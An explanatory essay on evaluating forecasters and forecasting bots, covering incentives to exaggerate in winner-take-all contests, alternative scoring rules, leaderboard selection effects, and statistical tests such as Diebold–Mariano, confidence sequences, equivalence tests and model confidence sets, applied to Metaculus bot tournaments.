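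Lichtendahl and Winkler described this incentive in 2007, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. They modelled two forecasters who care about their own score and also about beating each other. Such a forecaster typically does best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Competition can therefore make a forecaster look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

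*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters compete on one event, and the better score wins. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, they win only if the event does not happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report 91% instead, they win if it does happen, which they think is 80% likely. By their own estimate, exaggerating quadruples their chance of winning and worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.012 (derived).

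Real contestants do this. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict college basketball results. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that the winning method was to model both the games and the entries rivals were likely to submit, then search for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

While leading the 2010 football contest at York with a few matches left, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead from the second-placed player. Other players in the York contests gambled near the end. After the contest changed to log scoring, some put 100% on one outcome, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

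Protecting a lead can pay off even in a very long contest. Many people assumed that the usual rule, under which the highest total score wins, would encourage honesty once there were enough questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which one forecaster knows the true chance of every event, always either 10% or 90%, and all the rivals know nothing and answer 50%.

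With squared-error scoring, an informed forecaster who honestly reports the true probabilities, 90% or 10%, beats the others as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out against the odds. If they report 70% and 30% instead, they win as long as fewer than 40% do (derived). This *hedging* worsens their average score but makes their score steadier, which helps them win because they are so far ahead. Monroe and colleagues prove that hedging remains the better choice however many events there are.

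But the benefit is tiny in practice. With 32 events, the chance that at least 30% go against the odds is about one in a thousand (derived), so an honest forecaster would almost always win anyway.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two competitors will report close to what they believe if they are similar in skill and each is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and about how the events will turn out. This is because a forecaster's chance of winning rises with their total score along an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and nearly straight in the middle. In the middle, each extra point adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the best way to win is to maximize the expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means being honest. Near the ends the curve bends, so forecasters gain from taking risks when they are far behind and from avoiding them when they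 are far ahead.

This guarantee covers only two forecasters. In a larger field, each forecaster has to beat the highest of the other scores, which will probably be well above the forecaster's own expected score. Even a skilled forecaster is in effect behind, so Monroe and colleagues expect the temptation to exaggerate to return. They still conjecture that the best forecaster will usually win if there are enough questions. Their analysis uses the squared-error score, and they leave the log score for future work.

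*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a 2020 forum post, warned that prizes for the top few places distort forecasts. A Metaculus representative replied that with more than about 20 questions, extreme forecasts would probably be very unlikely to win. Den Rooijen's simulations cast doubt on that, because accurate contestants won more often by exaggerating even with 100 questions.

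The squared prize formula in today's bot tournament gives the leaders little reason to gamble. The expected square of a bot's total is the square of its mean plus its variance. For GreeneiBot2, the variance contributes only about 1%, so doubling the standard deviation of its total would raise its expected prize by about 3% if its mean stayed the same. For a bot with the same standard deviation but an expected total of 1,000, doubling it would raise the expected prize by more than half (both figures are derived). Exaggerating forecasts would also lower the mean, and the log score penalizes it heavily. But developers also care about finishing first, and the publicity for first place works much like a single prize for the winner.

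### Other ways to choose a winner

An organiser could remove the incentive to gamble by paying everyone in proportion to their score. The Metaculus representative objected that this would amount to betting and so raise legal problems. Other proposals keep a single prize but change how the organiser awards it.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule always names the same winner for the same forecasts and outcomes. It has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report will always do as well as the honest one. The researchers therefore use a lottery. For a single event with $n$ entrants, entrant $i$ wins with probability

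$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 minus the entrant's squared error. An entrant's chance of winning rises linearly with their own score, so they maximize it by maximizing their expected score. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 49.9% by reporting 91% (derived). Honesty is now the better choice, but the more accurate forecaster wins only slightly more than half the time.

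When there are several independent events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster is almost certain to win if there are enough events, but that takes a very large number. Suppose 173 bots answered 297 questions and one had an average Brier score 0.05 better than the others, which is a large advantage. That bot would win 1.80 lotteries on average, against about 1.72 for each of the others (derived), so the overall winner would be almost random.

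According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the lottery needs a number of events proportional to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of entrants. If everyone is honest, the usual rule needs only a number proportional to $\log n$.

In 2021, Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise that also adds randomness to the choice of winner, but much less, so that an entrant who gambles loses more in expected score than they gain in luck. Their rule needs about as few events as the usual one, but it makes entrants only approximately honest. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, no significant competition has used either method, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random.

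WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") is a proposed scoring method that involves no randomness. It compares forecasts with an estimate of each event's probability instead of with what happened. To score an entrant on one question, the organiser sets aside that entrant and that question and finds the most accurate of the other entrants on the remaining questions. The average of their forecasts on the question becomes the target, and the entrant's score is the squared distance from it. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score but a good WOMAC score.

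Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past competitions, including Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. They scored everyone on a random subset of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted the same people's squared errors on ten other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each subset size. WOMAC scores predicted the errors better than ordinary scores did.

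However, nobody has shown that WOMAC encourages honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium when the organiser scores entrants against the true probabilities, which no organiser knows. WOMAC would also give a bad score to an entrant who correctly disagreed with the leaders. That could matter in a bot tournament, where the leaders may share errors because they use the same models. The researchers assume instead that entrants' errors are independent.

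### Several entries from one maker

Someone who enters several bots gets several chances to be lucky. If a developer entered two copies of one bot, each with a standard error of 2.4 points and independent errors, the higher-scoring copy would beat its true score by an average of 1.4 points (derived). Copies that answer the same questions would share much of their luck, but even with a correlation of 0.8 the gain would be about 0.6 points (derived), close to the 0.65 points by which GreeneiBot2 won Spring 2026.

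Each person can enter only one prize-eligible bot, but other bots can still appear on the leaderboard. If the 65 Metac Bots were all equally good, with independent standard errors of 2 points, the top scorer would finish about 4.7 points above their average (derived). Someone who used these scores to choose a language model would therefore be choosing partly on luck.

Readers can count the entries on a public leaderboard, but not the versions a maker tests privately before publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere,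 which has its own models on the leaderboard.

A company that tests several variants and keeps the one with the highest observed rating will, on average, get a higher rating than if it had picked one variant in advance. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for its size. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another about 50 points from twenty.

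They also submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above its true level on average (derived). They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

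LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, and said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also objected to the simulation, which drew ratings from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real voting data, testing 50 identical variants produced a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

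An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives two reasons why the best of several variants scores well. The variant may really be better, in which case choosing it is a legitimate use of a benchmark. It may also have been lucky, and the part of its gain that comes from luck shrinks as votes accumulate.

This distinction is sound, and a gain of 100 points from luck alone looks far too high. But the operators' figure of 11 points assumes 3,000 votes, and luck adds more when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues are also right that readers can't correct for the effect without knowing how many variants a company tested. They recommended publishing every result, including those for private variants, and limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

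Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still privately test several unreleased variants, but the score of any variant they release now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. The new votes played no part in choosing the variant, so they are not biased in its favour.

A forecasting developer can safely try fifty prompts on old questions and enter the best one in a tournament. The old results will overstate that prompt's accuracy, but the tournament score will not, because the questions are new. A tournament score will overstate accuracy, however, if a developer enters many bots in one season and then advertises the best result. A season's score is never updated with new data, so the closest check is the same bot's score in the next season.

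## How do you test whether one forecaster is better than another?

Two forecasters who answer the same questions almost never get the same average score, so one of them comes out ahead even if they are equally good. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professionals and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. If the average squared error is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bonds, the survey did better, but possibly only by luck. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what is now the standard test of whether such a difference could be luck.

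### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test starts with the score difference on each question, $d_t$. The null hypothesis is that the true mean of these differences is zero. The analyst computes the observed mean, $\bar{d}$, and divides it by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SE}(\bar{d})}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and there are many questions, this statistic follows a standard bell curve, which gives the usual 5% cutoff of 1.96.

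The hard part is the standard error, because score differences are often related over time. Suppose two economists forecast inflation every month, six months ahead. Their January forecasts cover the period to July and their February forecasts the period to August. An oil shock in May affects both, so the score differences for neighbouring months tend to have the same sign. Diebold and Mariano allow for this by adding terms to the variance:

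$$\hat{\omega}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_j, \qquad \text{SE}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\hat{\omega}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ is how many steps ahead they look, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the ordinary variance of the differences, and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart. For forecasts six months ahead, the sum covers gaps of up to five months, because forecasts further apart share no future events.

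In small samples the original test finds significant differences too often. In 1997 Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two corrections, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe. One multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

With 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, this correction shrinks the statistic by about a third (derived). The other correction replaces the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which is wider when there are few observations, so with eight forecasts the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.36.

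Even the corrected test sometimes can't be computed. The covariances in the sum may be negative, and in a small sample they can make the whole variance estimate negative, so there is no standard error to divide by. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight.

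When $h$ is 1, the extra terms vanish, and the corrected statistic is exactly the one from a paired t-test, the standard textbook test for whether an average difference is zero. This is the test Metaculus used to compare the bot team with the Pros in Spring 2026. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each of the 99 shared questions, take the bot team's head-to-head score against the Pro team. This is already a score difference, and it is positive when the bots did better.
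2. Average the scores, which gives −1.25.
3. Divide their standard deviation, about 18, by the square root of 99. The standard error is 1.82 (derived from the published interval).
4. Divide −1.25 by 1.82, which gives a statistic of −0.69 (derived).

A test statistic of −0.69 corresponds to the published one-sided p-value of 0.247. With the same standard error, the Pros would have needed a lead of about 3.0 points for a one-sided p-value below 0.05, or about 3.6 points for a two-sided one (derived).

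The paired t-test treats the 99 questions as independent, although many of them could be affected by events in the same weeks. The extra terms in the Diebold–Mariano variance would not help much, because they suit a series of forecasts of one quantity, where forecasts close in time are the most likely to be related. In a tournament, consecutive questions may be about unrelated topics, and questions that share a cause may appear a month apart. Metaculus relies on its question weights to handle this problem, but they changed nothing for these 99 questions.

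### Points won or questions won

An even simpler test, the *sign test*, counts how many questions each forecaster won and ignores the margins. If both are equally likely to win any given question, their wins should look like coin flips.

Metaculus used a sign test on eight pairs of Metac Bots. The two bots in each pair ran the same language model, but one used a higher reasoning setting. The higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that would be 0.004, the same as eight heads in eight coin flips. Metaculus cautions that the eight comparisons are not fully independent, because every bot answered the same questions.

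A sign test comparing the bot team with the Pros gives a very different result from the t-test. The Pros outscored the bots on 63 of the 99 questions. If both sides were equally likely to win each question, the Pros would win 63 or more less than 1% of the time (derived). So there is good evidence that the Pros usually scored better on a question, but not good evidence that their average score was higher.

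Average score is a better measure of accuracy than number of wins, because counting wins rewards exaggeration. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time, and a rival gives 71%. The rival wins seven questions in ten, but loses more on the other three than they gain on the seven, and ends up behind by about 0.02 points per question (derived).

### Past forecasts, or the method behind them

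The Diebold–Mariano test uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it works whether a forecast came from an equation, a survey, a betting market or a private program. This makes it well suited to bots whose code is secret.

The test assumes that the mean and variance of the score differences stay the same throughout, and that the covariance between any two differences depends only on how far apart they are. Diebold accepts that this is probably never exactly true but argues that it is often close enough. Both forecasters usually have much of the same information, so shocks tend to affect both and cancel out in the difference. An analyst can also plot the differences to look for drift.

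Diebold complains that economists went on to use the test for a different purpose, deciding which of two statistical models was better. They would fit both models to the early part of a data set, have them "forecast" the later part, and apply the test to the results. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out how to do this properly when the forecasts depend on parameters that the researcher had to estimate. The null hypothesis is then about the models with their ideal parameter values, which are unknown.

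New questions are the only fair test of a language model, because leakage means that a bot's answers to old questions may not be real forecasts. Diebold's objection to holding data back is therefore weak for language models. He thinks it is usually a poor way to compare models, because it throws away information. Established methods compare models on all the data and penalise the more complicated one.

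Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, objected to West's approach for a different reason. They wanted to know which forecaster to trust next time, so they evaluated the whole *forecasting method*, meaning the model together with the estimation procedure and the choice of data. A large model may be correct in principle but forecast worse than a smaller, slightly wrong one because its many parameters are hard to estimate. In that case their test may favour the small model, while West's tends to favour the large one.

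Giacomini and White also changed the null hypothesis. The Diebold–Mariano null is that two forecasters are equally accurate on average, whereas theirs is that nothing known today helps predict which will be more accurate tomorrow. Two forecasters could be equally accurate on average and still violate this null, for example if one is reliably better in recessions and the other in booms. In the published version (2006), they propose a two-step rule that uses current information to choose a forecaster for the date being forecast.

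There is weak evidence that question type predicts whether bots or Pros will win. In Spring 2026, the bot team trailed the Pros on yes-or-no questions but led on numeric ones. The gap between the two results is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 if the scores vary equally on both types (derived). If the pattern were real, a user could rely on the Pros for yes-or-no questions and the bots for numeric ones, since a question's type is known in advance.

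### Bots that change in mid-season

The Metac Bots stayed the same throughout the Spring 2026 season, so a comparison of two of them tests two fixed set-ups. Developers could change their own bots during the season, so a comparison of two developers' bots may cover several versions of each.

The comparison is still a valid test of past forecasts. It can also be read as a test of method in Giacomini and White's broad sense, with the developer's habit of upgrading counted as part of the method. It is much weaker evidence about the version running when the season ends.

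Suppose two bots answer 100 questions. Bot A scores 10 points per question worse than bot B on the first 50. Its developer then installs a better model, and A scores 10 points per question better on the last 50. The average difference is zero, so a test on the whole season will rightly find no difference, but anyone choosing a bot for next month should prefer A. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 18 within each half, the last 50 questions alone give a test statistic of about 3.9 (derived). This split is fair only if the analyst makes it at the date of the upgrade, because searching the scores for the date that most favors A could make luck look like skill.

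A change of this kind also distorts the standard error. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) shows that when relative accuracy shifts over time, the Diebold–Mariano test finds significant differences too rarely. The test compares each score difference with the average for the whole period, so it treats a lasting shift as noise. In the example above, the correct standard error is 1.8. The plain t-test would estimate about 2.1, which is a small error. The version with covariance terms for gaps of up to ten questions would estimate about 4.7, because the scores within each half look related (all derived).

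One solution is to measure each difference between the forecasters' scores from a local average, which moves as their relative accuracy changes. The null hypothesis is still that the forecasters were equally accurate on average over the period studied. They could be equal over one period and clearly different over another.

### Weighted tests at Metaculus

In 2024 Metaculus settled on a standard method for its tournaments, a version of the paired t-test that gives related questions less weight. The average score and standard deviation use the weights, and the sum of the weights replaces the number of questions in the standard error and the t-distribution.

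Metaculus worried that the t-test would be overconfident, because it assumes a bell curve and head-to-head scores have fat tails. It therefore checked the results with a weighted bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws questions at random from those the bot answered, with probability proportional to their weights, and adds up the scores in each draw. If the total is positive in more than 97.5% of the draws, the bot counts as significantly better than the Pros, and if it is positive in fewer than 2.5%, as significantly worse.

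The bootstrap's intervals were generally narrower than the t-test's, as with mf-bot-3, and nine bots were significantly worse than the Pros under the bootstrap, compared with eight under the t-test. The bootstrap failed badly on very small samples. SynapseSeer, which later came third in Spring 2026, had questions with a total weight of only 5 at the time. Its interval was −115 to 130 points with the t-test and −4 to 10 with the bootstrap.

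The bootstrap is unreliable for small samples because it can only reuse the observed scores. If a bot's first five scores all happen to be positive, every repetition has a positive total, and you would conclude from the bootstrap that the bot is better than the Pros. The t-test avoids this problem by using a wider distribution when there are few questions.

That explains only part of the gap. In theory, a bootstrap interval is about a third narrower than a t-test interval with five questions, and only about 6% narrower with 30 (derived). SynapseSeer's was more than 90% narrower. The interval for the bot mf-bot-3 shrank from 42 points wide to 29, which is also more than theory predicts unless the bot had answered very few questions. Something in the way Metaculus ran the two calculations probably contributed, so the comparison is weak evidence that bootstrapping is overconfident in large samples.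 The t-test was still the safer choice.

Metaculus also runs only one main test per season. Testing every bot against the Pros would produce some false positives, and dealing with those requires methods designed for many entrants. Metaculus instead picks ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer, combines them into a team, and tests that team on the questions the Pros did answer. The luck that helped a bot get picked therefore does not directly affect the test.

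### Checking a live leaderboard

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the number of questions was fixed in advance, or at least did not depend on the scores. Leaderboards make this rule easy to break, because a developer can check the standings every week and announce a win as soon as the lead becomes significant.

Testing the difference between two bots repeatedly as questions resolve gives luck more chances to produce a significant result. If the bots are equally good and someone tests the difference once, the chance of a false positive is 5%. If they test it at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%. If they test it after every one of 100 questions, it is about 37% (both derived). If they keep testing with no limit on the number of questions, a false positive is eventually certain.

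The simplest remedy is to choose the analysis and its date before the season starts and ignore any earlier result. Metaculus recommended committing to the method beforehand for a related reason, which is that once the results are known, one can usually find a scoring method that supports whatever conclusion one prefers.

That remedy doesn't suit a leaderboard like ForecastBench's, which has no final day. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that stays valid however often people check the results and whenever they stop. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference at one chosen moment. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each question, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true average difference up to that point.

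The idea behind it comes from gambling, and *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a coin. If a coin is fair or biased towards tails, a player who keeps betting on heads at even odds cannot expect to make money. A player who gets rich has therefore gathered evidence that the coin favours heads.

To compare forecasters, a statistician starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that A is better than B, on terms that would not be profitable if A were no better. A result called Ville's inequality puts the chance that the dollar *ever* grows to $20 at no more than 5%. Once it does, the statistician can reject the claim that A is no better, with the same error rate as a test at the 5% level, no matter how many times anyone has looked. In the simplest version, the money after $n$ questions is

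$$E_n = \exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i - \frac{n\lambda^2c^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is A's score minus B's, $c$ is the largest difference possible on one question, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, fixed beforehand. The money grows if A's total lead rises faster than the penalty in the second term. If A's Brier score is better by a steady 0.05 and the bet is the best possible size, the dollar reaches $20 after about 2,400 questions (derived). Growth is this slow because the formula allows for the largest possible difference on every question. Choe and Ramdas use it only to introduce their main method, which adapts to how much the score differences vary.

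One study used a confidence sequence to compare FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with probabilities from Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The sequence favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onwards.

The method also doesn't assume that the forecasters stay the same, so it suits bots that change in mid-season. It tests whether one forecaster has been better *on average* so far. An earlier method, by Henzi and Ziegel, tests the stricter hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every moment. Arnold and colleagues show how that can mislead by simulating a forecaster who is perfect six days a week and slightly off on Sundays. A powerful test would reject the strict hypothesis for this forecaster, even though it is the best on average.

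The main theorems need scores with fixed upper and lower limits, which Metaculus's log scores lack. Metaculus caps yes-or-no forecasts, but the cap still allows a head-to-head score of 691 points on one question, when the typical spread in Spring 2026 was 18. An interval that allowed for the full range on all 99 questions would extend at least 190 points either side of the average (the 691 and 190 figures are derived). Choe and Ramdas offer an approximate version for scores without limits, but it relies on a large sample.

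The other obstacle is lost power. Kulane's (2023) master's thesis, *Assessing the Benefits of Save Anytime-Valid Inference for Macroeconomic Data*, examines this loss for samples of fewer than 600 forecasts, a range that includes every Metaculus season. By a rough calculation, an approximate confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest at 99 questions extends about 3.0 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary interval. The Spring 2026 interval would widen from [−4.9, 2.4] to about [−6.8, 4.3], and restoring its original width would take about 2.4 times as many questions (derived). For a season with a fixed end, committing to a single test is better.

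### When the difference is not significant

A significant result is evidence that one forecaster is better, though the difference may be tiny if there were thousands of questions. A non-significant result can mean that the forecasters are equally good, or that there were too few questions to tell them apart. This is why Metaculus warned readers not to treat its Spring 2026 result as a tie.

Showing that two forecasters are about equally good requires an *equivalence test*. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Unlike in an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, in either direction. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and declares the forecasters equivalent only if both are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90%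 confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

For Spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 (derived). The bot team and the Pros would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, because the data are compatible with a Pro lead of 4. The summer season was noisier, and its 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.1 (derived). The teams therefore fail the test for that season even with a margin of 5 points, although the Pros' measured lead was smaller than in spring.

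The result depends heavily on the margin, so the analyst has to choose it before seeing the scores and be able to justify it. Five points is a wide margin, since a forecaster who gives 65% to events that happen half the time loses about 5 points per question to one who gives 50%. A forecaster who gives 57% loses about 1 point (both derived), which is closer to what most people would call negligible.

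An equivalence test needs far more questions when its margin is smaller. If the two teams were exactly equal and the standard deviation of their score differences were 18, the test would need about 110 questions to succeed 80% of the time with a margin of 5 points, and about 2,800 with a margin of 1 point (both derived).

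## Which entrants could still be the best?

The tests described so far compare two forecasters whom someone picked before seeing the scores. The 173 bots on the Spring 2026 leaderboard form 14,878 pairs, and most readers look only at the bots near the top, which are there partly by luck. A more useful question is which bots could still be the most accurate, given the scores. Any method that answers it has to correct for the number of comparisons.

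### Many tests at once

Suppose someone flips 100 fair coins five times each. Any one coin has a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads every time, so about three of the 100 will probably do so. A person who looked at only one of those three would calculate a p-value of 0.03 and conclude that the coin was biased.

Each extra test is another chance for luck to look like a real effect, a problem called *multiple testing*. If all 173 bots were exactly as good as the Pros and Metaculus tested each bot at the 5% level, it would expect about nine false positives.

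The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 coins, each coin needs a p-value below 0.0005, which eleven heads in a row would give. The chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the chances for each test, or 100 × 0.0005 = 5%, however closely the tests are related.

*Holm's correction*, from 1979, gives the same protection and detects more real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/$m$, the next below 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, and the analyst stops at the first p-value that misses its cutoff. The cutoff can rise because each real difference already found leaves one fewer test that could give a false positive.

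Both corrections limit the chance of making even one false claim. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. Their procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × $k$/$m$, and accepts the claims with the $k$ smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

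The table applies all three methods to five invented bots, each tested against the same benchmark.

| Bot | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| W | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| X | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Y | 0.045 | 0.010 | not reached | 0.040 |
| Z | 0.300 | 0.010 | not reached | 0.050 |

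Without a correction, four bots beat the benchmark. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, Holm two and Bonferroni one. A developer looking for bots worth studying further can accept a few false leads, so controlling the false discovery rate with Benjamini–Hochberg suits them. Someone announcing that a particular bot beats the Pros needs the stricter protection of Holm or Bonferroni.

### Is the best bot better than a benchmark?

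Bonferroni and Holm are too strict when the entrants resemble one another. If 173 people entered identical copies of one bot, there would be only one test, but Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 173. In 2000 the econometrician Halbert White published a test that accounts for this resemblance.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, illustrates the problem with a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to those who got the correct prediction and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, about 98 of an initial 100,000 people would have seen only correct predictions (derived), and some of them might pay for the next one.

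The *reality check* tests the null hypothesis that even the best of the forecasters is no better than a benchmark chosen in advance. Let $\bar d_k$ be forecaster $k$'s average lead over the benchmark on $n$ questions. The test statistic is the largest lead, scaled by the square root of $n$:

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$$

To find out how large $V$ could be by luck, a computer bootstraps the questions. For each new sample, it takes each forecaster's average lead $\bar d_k^*$ and computes

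$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k)$$

Subtracting $\bar d_k$ simulates the case where every forecaster is exactly as good as the benchmark. The computer repeats the resampling many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which $V^*$ is at least as large as $V$. Each draw takes a whole question, with every forecaster's score on it, so forecasters who get lucky on the same questions in the real data also do so in the samples, and identical copies of a bot count as one.

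With 173 independent bots, each with a standard error of 2 points, the best would need to lead the benchmark by about 6.9 points for a p-value below 0.05. A single bot chosen in advance would need a lead of only 3.3 points (both derived). If the bots share some of their luck, the required lead is between these two figures.

The test covers only the forecasters the analyst includes, so it cannot correct for versions a maker tried on the same questions and left out.

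Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, found that the reality check also has a flaw, because adding poor and irrelevant forecasters to the comparison makes it harder for a good one to pass. This has two causes, and an example shows both. Suppose one bot leads the benchmark by 5 points with a standard error of 2. Tested on its own, it has a p-value of 0.006.

Adding 100 bots that are each 30 points behind the benchmark, with the same standard error and independent errors, raises the p-value to 0.47 (derived). None of these bots could plausibly be better than the benchmark, but the reality check treats every forecaster as exactly as good as the benchmark, so each added bot counts as another chance for a lucky lead of 5 points.

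The other cause is that the reality check compares leads in points, without allowing for how noisy each one is. Suppose we add only one bad and very erratic bot, with a standard error of 10 points. In the imaginary world it often beats the benchmark by more than 5 points, so adding it raises the p-value from 0.006 to 0.31 (derived).

Hansen's *test of superior predictive ability*, published in 2005, fixes both problems. It divides each lead by its own standard error, and it no longer raises forecasters who are clearly worse than the benchmark to the benchmark's level. With 99 questions, "clearly worse" means more than about 1.75 standard errors behind (derived). The 100 hopeless bots then have almost no effect on the result.

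Hansen's version is better for an open bot tournament, which attracts many weak entrants. Both versions need a benchmark chosen without looking at the scores. The Pros would qualify but the top-ranked bot would not, so neither test can be used to identify which bots might be the best in the field.

### The model confidence set

Hansen and two colleagues designed a method for exactly that question. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, start with the whole field and remove the worst performer again and again, until the remaining ones are too close to tell apart. The result is a *model confidence set*, which contains the truly best forecaster with a stated probability, such as 95%. In its usual form, the procedure for bots is:

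1. Put every bot in the set.
2. For each pair of bots $i$ and $j$ in the set, divide the average score difference by its standard error, as in the Diebold–Mariano test. The test statistic is the largest result, ignoring signs:

$$T = \max_{i,j}\left|\frac{\bar d_{ij}}{\text{SE}(\bar d_{ij})}\right|$$

3. Find the critical value, the level that $T$ would exceed only 5% of the time if all the bots in the set were equally good. A computer resamples the questions, as in the reality check, and subtracts each pair's observed difference. If neighbouring questions are related, it draws them in blocks.
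4. If $T$ is below the critical value, stop. Every bot still in the set is a member of the model confidence set.
5. Otherwise, remove the losing bot in the pair that produced $T$, and go back to step 2.

In an invented example, four bots answer 100 questions. Their average scores are 18 for A, 16 for B, 13 for C and 8 for D. For each pair of bots, the score differences have a standard deviation of 20, so the average difference has a standard error of 2. Instead of a bootstrap, the example uses the critical values for bell-curve errors, which are 2.57 for four bots, 2.34 for three and 1.96 for two.

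In round one, the widest gap is the 10 points between A and D, so $T$ is 5.0. This is above 2.57, so D is eliminated. In round two, the widest gap is the 5 points between A and C, so $T$ is 2.5. This is above 2.34, so C is eliminated. In round three, only A and B remain. They are 2 points apart, so $T$ is 1.0 and the procedure stops. The model confidence set is A and B.

Each bot also has a p-value, the significance level at which it would drop out. The three rounds give p-values of less than 0.001 for D, about 0.03 for C and 0.32 for B (all derived). The last survivor, A, gets 1 by convention. C would therefore be in a 99% confidence set but is not in a 95% one.

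Each bot gets the largest p-value from any round up to and including the one that removes it. If the rounds had p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, the third bot removed would get 0.04. At a 3% level, the procedure would stop in round two, so it would never remove that bot.

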